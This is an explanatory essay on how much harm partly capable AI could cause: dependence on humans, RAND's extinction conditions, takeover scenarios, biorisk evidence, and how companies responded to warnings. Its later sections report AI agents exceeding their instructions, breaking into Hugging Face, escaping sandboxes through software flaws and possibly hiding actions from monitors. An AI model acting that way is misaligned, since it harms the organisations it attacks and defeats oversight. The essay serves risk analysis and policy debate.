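People have already campaigned to keep an AI model running, apparently without the model planning it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

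*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of this protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for practical purposes, such as a business built around its output. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a fairly small group produced a lot of the protest. Many users also objected to losing the choice of which model to use, whatever they thought of this one.

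OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. It had explained in January that it restored the model after the first retirement because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). By February, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on any given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Even so, a petition to keep it reportedly gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and some users in China wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank (National Herald, *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*). Others began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

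*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts about the campaign to save GPT-4o, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Supporters were still active in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). One had just proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, which would permanently end its power to withdraw GPT-4o.

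The protests delayed the retirement by about six months but didn't prevent it. They mattered because OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen and no urgent reason to refuse. If GPT-4o had been breaking into hospitals, the company would presumably have acted differently. But the people in charge may not agree on how dangerous a model is. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025, when paying customers could still use it.

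*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of the safety of successive GPT models, mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without any hidden motive, because companies train models that people like and users then defend them. A system that did have a motive to avoid retirement could use the same attachment deliberately.

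### What dependence does achieve

People are still considerably safer from a capable planner if it depends on them. An AI that understands it needs people has good reason to avoid frightening those who maintain it and to keep the economy running. It might even protect people from other dangers, such as a war that would destroy the chip factories.

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* goes furthest in arguing that needing people would make an AI less likely to harm them. Its author, who has worked on Google's data centre hardware, thinks most people don't realise how often computers break. An AI that seeks its own survival, as a means to almost any other goal, would therefore want people around to repair it. It would also want them around in case of accidents it hadn't planned for, since a disaster that disabled machines might spare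 humans. For these reasons the author lowers their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070, from 15 to 5 per cent.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating them away. The author agreed that gradual replacement might be likely, but thought it could take a century and end with humans merged with machines, which didn't seem so bad. A commenter asked why the AI would choose improved humans over robots that did what it wanted, a question the post doesn't answer well.

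Other commenters thought the AI would worry less about repairs than about people discovering its plans or building a rival. It might keep people alive but without real power. One argued that a data centre could run for perhaps a decade without maintenance if the AI kept many disks switched off as spares. The parts that fail first, such as fans, are also much easier to make than chips. The drop to 5 per cent therefore looks too large, although the underlying point about repairs is sound.

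The more dependable benefit is time. An AI that has to wait for automated mines, power stations and chip factories gives people years to test it, improve their safeguards and notice what it is doing. The post suggests watching for a fully automated data centre that can keep itself going without the global supply chain. This is a useful warning sign because it is physical and hard to hide, and companies could agree in advance how to respond. But the time helps only if people use it, and the companies that build AI also have the most to gain from automating its upkeep.

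### Parasites and their hosts

Deadly parasites sometimes evolve to be milder. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, the virus killed over 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years, somewhat milder strains had become more common, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to other rabbits. People may be tempted to compare an AI that kills humanity to a parasite that kills its host, and to expect milder AIs to evolve in the same way.

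But the milder strains of the virus still killed most of the rabbits they infected. Natural selection favours parasites that spread, and many spread well while killing their hosts. Some wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars, and the larvae eat the caterpillar alive and leave when they no longer need it. An AI that cooperated until it had its own factories would resemble these wasps more than the virus.

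The comparison with the myxoma virus fails because there is only one humanity. Myxoma became milder because there were millions of rabbits, and the strains that killed too fast infected fewer of them. If an AI killed everyone and then failed, no people would be left to sustain a gentler AI. Developers do select against harmful AI by retiring systems that cause visible harm, but this works only if the developers survive the harm. Restraint about the largest harms would have to come from the AI's foresight or its training. Unlike a virus, an AI with enough foresight to spare the people it depends on could also plan to stop needing them.

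## How much harm could a dependent AI do?

An AI that attacked people without realising how much it needed them could kill millions and destroy itself. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on catastrophic AI risk, uses a case like this to distinguish two kinds of advantage that an AI might have over humanity. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in technology and other resources big enough for the AI to dominate the world. A major strategic advantage only has to be big enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, which Sotala defines as serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths.

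In his example, an AI launches an attack to destroy human civilisation. The attack kills much of humanity, but the AI doesn't survive it either. The AI had a major advantage but not a decisive one, because it didn't survive to dominate anything.

It would be much easier for a dependent AI to cause a catastrophe than to rule the world, which would require keeping power stations and chip factories working for years. It could cause a catastrophe if it kept running until the damage was done, and the electricity grid would probably last long enough if that took hours or days.

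### Crucial capabilities and the world's defences

Sotala calls an ability a crucial capability if it is enough to make an AI a catastrophic risk even when the AI isn't superhuman at everything. His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expects there are others. He argues that an AI doesn't have to surpass people on every dimension of intelligence, only on the ones that allow it to do great damage. This is his reply to people who dismiss worries about superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions.

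The level of skill at which a capability becomes crucial depends on the world's defences. An agent that finds software flaws is more dangerous if hospitals take six months to install updates than if they take a day. A fairly small improvement in defence can also determine whether an epidemic grows or shrinks. Suppose each person infected with a new disease infects three others. If nobody does anything, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. If public health measures prevent 60 per cent of infections, each person infects 1.2 others and the tenth round has about six new infections. At 70 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out.

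Better disease monitoring and faster software updates would raise the level of skill an AI needs to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody learned how to give AI systems better goals. But that level could also fall without any change in the AI, for example if a government cut its public health budget.

Some catastrophes take little skill to cause. Sotala notes that whoever commands a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI with the same authority wouldn't need to be clever either, and people might give an AI authority for commercial reasons. He imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by ignoring it. A test of the model's skills would miss this danger, just as a test of MCAS's intelligence would have missed the danger to the Boeing 737 MAX.

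Several weak systems could also do more damage than one. In another of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build AI systems that aren't yet very capable, and some of these systems rebel early because they expect stronger rivals to overtake them. People contain them, but only after they have done catastrophic damage. He adds that a catastrophe could leave institutions less able to plan and cooperate, so the next AI to get out of control might do even more harm.

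### RAND's study of extinction

Extinction is much harder to cause, because even a few thousand survivors could prevent it. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction unless every human died.

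The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They identified three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. But even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded, the team thinks some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

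The team was less certain about disease. They considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but couldn't determine whether it was a likely one. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them after the rest of society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgement that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, so AI's need for human upkeep could save the last survivors.

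Heating the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and the team concluded that enough of them could leave humans nowhere to live. But people could do this without AI, and the team was unsure what AI would contribute.

From these cases they derived four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

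1. An objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. This is reassuring about systems with narrow goals, because an agent pursuing a high score on a test may break into a company but has no reason to hunt down isolated survivors.

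The fourth condition, that the AI can survive without human maintainers, may not be necessary in every scenario. It matters in the disease scenario because the AI has to act again after society collapses. For the heating scenario, The Sociable lists the minimum requirements as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. It doesn't include survival without maintainers, presumably because the gases would go on warming the planet after the AI had stopped. Dependence on people therefore protects them less against harms that continue by themselves, though the AI in the heating scenario would still need many people to do the manufacturing without realising what it was for.

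The study's finding that three routes are very difficult doesn't rule out a fourth, and an AI or a human group might combine several. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from one pathway, but a claim about total risk has to consider the alternatives. The RAND team acknowledges that combinations would raise the danger, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one.

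### Could control come before killing?

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team looked for ways to kill everyone directly, when an AI could take control first. Conquerors rarely kill all of their subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. By the Observatory's calculation, Germany gained control by killing about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it needed.

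Scaled to today's world population, the Dutch figure would be about a million deaths, a tenth of Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing, but the argument would hold even if the ratio were much higher. An AI might therefore gain a decisive advantage without causing what he would call a catastrophe.

The Observatory's reply exposes a gap in RAND's study, although a reader fairly complained that it changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study only extinction. An AI that already ruled people could order them to give it control of physical systems and would have much less to hide. It could also build robots openly until it no longer needed human maintainers. Three of RAND's four conditions would then be easier to meet.

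An AI that took control would still lack the objective of causing human extinction. The Observatory writes that extinction could follow control "if desired" but doesn't explain why a ruling AI would desire it. Taking control would also be difficult. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

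The comparison with 1940 is also weakest on dependence. The German army had factories and farms at home, so it didn't need Dutch workers to keep its tanks running. An AI that took over the world while it still needed tens of millions of people to keep it running would have to rely on people it had just conquered, and they could sabotage it. Its control might also be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence.

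So the Observatory's reply is a strong argument against treating the RAND study as general reassurance about AI. It is a weaker argument that extinction is likely, because the AI would face the difficulty of ruling people until it no longer needed them, instead of the difficulty of killing everyone.

### Turchin's route without nanotechnology

Stories in which AI kills everyone at once often rely on nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and assemble things atom by atom. Alexey Turchin explains why in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Such machines would be quick to build and easy to hide, could kill everyone before anyone fought back, would run without human help, and would give the AI a new source of computing power. Many people consider both nanotechnology and vastly superhuman intelligence unlikely, so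 they doubt stories that require both.

Turchin therefore imagines a world where neither is possible. His AI takes power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser of an elected leader. It then has robots build more robots, data centres and chip factories until it can do without people. It attacks the rest of the world only after that, using several kinds of weapon together.

He thinks the AI needs robots only if it wants to kill everyone and keep the planet. Without robots, it could still kill everyone and itself, which is close to Sotala's case, or rule people without killing them, which is the Observatory's case.

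The scenario is easier to believe than one with nanotechnology, but it would unfold more slowly and be harder to hide. Turchin says the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, guesses this might take about a year, and admits hiding it could be difficult. If it started at a thousandth of that size, it would have to double ten times in the year, or about once every five weeks. A slower build-up would give other governments and other AI systems more time to notice and attack it.

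### A trial of AI help in biology

Of the crucial capabilities, biology has the best direct evidence on whether AI skill leads to real-world ability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some answers.

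Participants received safety training but had to work out the experimental procedures themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, and the trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate. There were signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated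 that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The models were better at explaining procedures than at choosing materials, and they often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

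### Anthropic's two levels of biological risk

Anthropic's statements about its 2026 models seem to conflict with this trial. The company uses two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a CB-1 model as one that can give specific, practical information and save even experts time. According to the notes, Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

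Anthropic publishes its conclusions in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic places both models at CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating in July.

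These conclusions are consistent with the trial because they concern different models, users and kinds of help. The trial used models from mid-2025. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic says that its older models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't meaningfully help even skilled users with dangerous biological research, while newer ones can handle far more complex work. The people in the trial were also novices, who had to learn hands-on skills as well as find information. A well-equipped team already has those skills and may gain a lot from advice that a beginner couldn't use.

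Anthropic's view of less capable users is closer to the trial's result. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain.

The line between the two levels has also moved. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires a model to do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold". The new standard sounds considerably harder to meet, so Mythos 5, which was judged to fall below CB-2, might have been judged differently under the old one.

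Outsiders have limited ways to check such findings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later model, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May 2026.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September Anthropic described five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. It banned the scientists but said it couldn't claim that they intended harm, and the same research might lead to a vaccine. The cases are therefore evidence of what the models can do, but not evidence that anyone made a weapon.

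In the trial and in these cases, people did the laboratory work or planned to. When someone misuses an AI, that person does the laboratory work, but the RAND team thinks an AI acting alone would need either human helpers or robots that could do many kinds of physical task.

### The sceptical case

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. In his view, developers are trying to build AI systems that don't want to kill or enslave everyone, and humanity is safe as long as they succeed before any AI becomes capable of conquering the planet.

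An AI may or may not want to conquer the world, and may or may not be able to, which gives four outcomes. One that neither wants to nor can is a flawed tool, which may still hurt people. One that can but doesn't want to is a powerful friend. If it wants to but can't, its failed attempt is a visible warning shot that leads people to take precautions. Only an AI that both wants to and can is an extinction threat. titotal expects AI systems to remain flawed tools or warning shots for a very long time.

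titotal's case rests largely on how hard it would be to defeat humanity. Developers correct the flaws that affect a system's main task, but other flaws can remain. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories never spoiled his chess, and an AI that is brilliant at its job might be just as unreliable about everything else. Even an intelligent system would also need to run experiments. titotal's own field relies on approximations because solving the exact equations would take an impossible amount of computing power, and only testing can show whether an approximation works. An AI planning a takeover would face many steps that need testing, so it would need time, make mistakes and risk discovery. The biology trial offers some support, since participants with expert-level advice still mostly failed at the lab work.

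He also doubts that one system would have all the necessary skills. The best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. If specialised AI systems likewise beat general ones, a rebellious system would face thousands of equally powerful AI systems, each better than it at something. Each failed rebellion would also lead people to improve their defences, making the next one harder.

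Each of these points is reasonable, and together they explain why extinction should be much less likely than any single alarming skill suggests. RAND's conditions support the same view. If a future AI had an independent 30 per cent chance of meeting each of the three conditions about ability, it would have a 2.7 per cent chance of meeting all three, and it would still need the objective of causing extinction.

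But the chances may not be independent. If one improvement in general reasoning produces all three abilities at once, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. A commenter on titotal's essay raises a related objection to the Fischer example, arguing that companies will train AI to plan strategy, influence people, secure computers and run large organisations because those skills make money. The commenter adds that running a multinational company has much more in common with taking over the world than chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Another commenter replied that an AI would still have to outperform nearly every specialist, human or AI, in each of these fields, and guessed that the annual chance of human extinction over the next ten years was about one in a million.

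A small chance per system can also add up across many systems. In one of titotal's stories, each AI has a one in a billion chance of being able to conquer the world. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one could do it is 0.1 per cent with a million systems and 63 per cent with a billion. Copies of one model aren't independent, so adding more of them raises the chance much less.

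A third commenter argued that if one AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal answered that what happens in the meantime affects the outcome, because humanity wins if the difficulty of taking over the world grows faster than AI's ability to do it. That requires people to act on the warnings.

titotal's argument is about extinction, and it leaves room for enormous harm. His example of a warning shot is a flawed AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it. That is exactly the number at which Sotala begins to speak of catastrophe, so the two could agree that a partially capable system might cause one. titotal also considers malicious people a much greater threat than AI acting on its own.

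### Requirements for each size of harm

The table lists what an AI acting on its own appears to need. The first row is based on recorded cases, and the others are based on untested arguments. In any row, people who cooperate with the AI could supply skills it lacks.

| Outcome | Skills | Independence from people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | One fast or expert skill, or control of one important system | None beyond ordinary operation | Knight Capital and the Boeing 737 MAX |
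| Catastrophe | One crucial capability strong enough to beat existing defences, or authority over a very destructive system | Enough to keep running until the damage is done | Sotala's argument, with partial evidence from tests of hacking and biology |
| Extinction in which the AI also perishes | Control of physical systems, persuasion and concealment, plus a way to reach isolated survivors | Able to run after society collapses, unless the harm continues by itself | RAND's scenarios |
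| Extinction in which the AI carries on | All of the above, plus the ability to run and rebuild its own supply chain | Complete, with robots doing all the physical work | Turchin's argument and Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI |

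## Would people stop a partly capable system in time?

An AI needs less skill to cause a disaster if the people who could stop it respond badly. In most AI takeover stories, humanity defends itself fairly well, so the AI has to be brilliant to win. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected scenarios in which a moderately capable AI succeeds because institutions fail to take obvious steps. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, although the systems in the post are only slightly better than people at the relevant work.

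### The low-competence argument

In the post's main scenario, such systems help human sympathisers develop a dangerous virus. The research is slow and needs many experiments, and some of it appears on public blogs and forums. Some people object but have no authority, and those in charge are busy, believe that the danger is exaggerated, or are taking part. The post also describes imagined cases in which a ministry orders a company to turn off a safety filter to keep industry competitive, and companies reject a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2 per cent. The AI systems in the post have goals that anyone could recognise as bad, unlike those in Critch's production web.

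The post supports this with examples of carelessness at AI companies, though its author vouches for them only "to my best knowledge". A coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward in a training run, so the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and found out after the run finished. A director of alignment at Meta connected an agent to her real email, and when it started deleting messages, she had to run to her computer to stop it. Another agent at Meta posted bad advice without approval, and an employee who followed it temporarily exposed sensitive data to colleagues.

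If the examples are accurate, they are good evidence that expert organisations make elementary mistakes, but weaker evidence that people would ignore a disaster for years, since somebody noticed the problem in each case.

The slow pace of the scenario also gives people many chances to intervene. Suppose the virus project takes two years, and each month there is an independent 10 per cent chance that someone with authority shuts it down. The project then has an 8 per cent chance of finishing. If the monthly chance of a shutdown is 2 per cent, the project's chance of finishing rises to 62 per cent. The argument therefore depends on institutions performing very badly for a long time, not just blundering occasionally.

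A commenter on the post objects that a disaster would probably stop AI development before it killed everyone. AI research needs working chip factories, laboratories and software, and many disasters could disrupt those while leaving survivors. In the commenter's example, bots that are good at hacking but bad at writing secure code fill the internet with scams, viruses and plausible but worthless research papers. Hidden flaws spread through machine-learning software and perhaps into chip designs. People go back to using paper, and chip production mostly stops.

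This is a good reason to think catastrophe is much more likely than extinction. But AI development would stop only if the disaster damaged the industries behind it, and a pandemic might kill millions of people while leaving the data centres intact.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic about ordinary safeguards. Their 2025 Knight Institute paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters worse. In a set of slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared people are for such risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

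In May 2026, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* developed the argument by comparing resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous technology out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and downloadable models are only months behind the best. Restrictions might therefore delay the spread of dangerous AI by a few months, and a cheaper way to train models could end that delay.

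Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them for free. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. But software companies responded with faster updates, better browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that need much better protection.

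These comparisons are more convincing about misuse than about AI acting on its own. A traditional flaw-finding tool doesn't go on to attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But many of the same defences would work against both. A hospital that installs updates quickly is harder for either a criminal or a misaligned agent to break into.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, and they describe the US federal government as poor at the necessary coordination. They therefore agree with the low-competence post about much of the evidence. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, while the post's author doubts that institutions will solve even fairly easy problems.

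*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still allows that some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose may be right, because defences have to keep up with attackers. Building resilience therefore makes sense even for people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

### The warning-shot argument

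Another commenter on the low-competence post hopes that a near miss with severe damage will make organisations more careful. The post's author shares this hope and thinks that most futures where humanity survives include something like it. According to the warning-shot argument, weaker AI systems will fail first and visibly, so people will learn from those failures before stronger systems arrive. For this to work, people have to notice the failure, explain it correctly, and act before AI becomes much more capable.

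The argument works best for systems too limited to hide their failures. An AI that behaves well until it can win gives no warning.

People noticed the failures of 2026 that are now public, but some only after months. AISI discovered its agents' unsanctioned actions after three days. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and OpenAI took another week to recognise the agents as its own. Anthropic didn't discover its earliest break-in for about three months.

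Other incidents also took a long time to become public. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two more, one in May involving the software library RubyGems and one in June at an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only after the attack on Hugging Face.

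By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many may be trivial.

In early July, OpenAI's staff at first mistook the agents' message board for an ordinary security fault and restarted the tests. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

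Later investigations were much better, partly because outsiders took part. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

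### What the companies paused and resumed

The companies did act on these warnings. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company then resumed smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI says that run restarted on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

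OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents reached the live internet by using software flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is moderately reassuring, but the company was testing its own defences.

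On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a warning working, since the company apparently found the problem before release and gave up a product. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was available about seven weeks later. Zvi, in *AI #195*, describes it as level with Anthropic's best public model on one index of capability, so the decision didn't keep OpenAI behind the leading models for long.

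Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was at least six weeks (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

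Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date and decides when its safeguards are good enough, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. But the blogger believes something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

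These pauses were short compared with the pace of AI progress. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 6 per cent in 11 days and 27 per cent in six weeks. A short pause can still be valuable if it leads to lasting repairs, as some of OpenAI's apparently did, but it gives people outside the company little time to respond.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The two therefore disagree less about partially capable systems than it seems.

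### The White House accord

The US government has mostly relied on AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. A few days before the signing, President Trump said the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

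On 3 December, the companies agreed to some deadlines for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors within 173 days of the break-in at Hugging Face. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow about 2.7-fold in that time. This is a fast response for government, but a slow one when people have to act on a warning before AI becomes much more capable.

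Other parts of the government have more power. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around February 2027.

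According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Authorities could block a model that failed tests or lacked adequate safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of this kind. OpenAI's agents first attacked the company's software store on 8 May, and the company identified them as the source of the break-in 73 days later. At that speed, 14 days would have been far too short to discover the problem. A team deliberately looking for trouble would presumably need less time.

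### Access, reporting and emergency plans

Partially capable systems have uneven skills, so a company can set different limits for different dangers. It can keep an agent that is good at hacking off the internet while giving internet access to one that is good at chemistry. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls on the later steps of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These controls would work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on the developer's safeguards.

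OpenAI's September tests are evidence for using such limits, but also against relying on them alone. Its agents found ways through the barriers, though the company reports that an easy escape would have been hard to hide from its monitors.

The tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had fixed it in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so users remained exposed for months. To be resilient, a society has to get repairs to users as well as find faults.

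Incident reporting would help people notice failures and learn from other companies' mistakes. In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommend that governments consider making reporting mandatory and protect employees who report incidents. Events in 2026 support this recommendation, since Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's announcement. The European Union already requires some reporting, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that the rules have important limits and that regulators need to interpret them in light of the rules' purpose.

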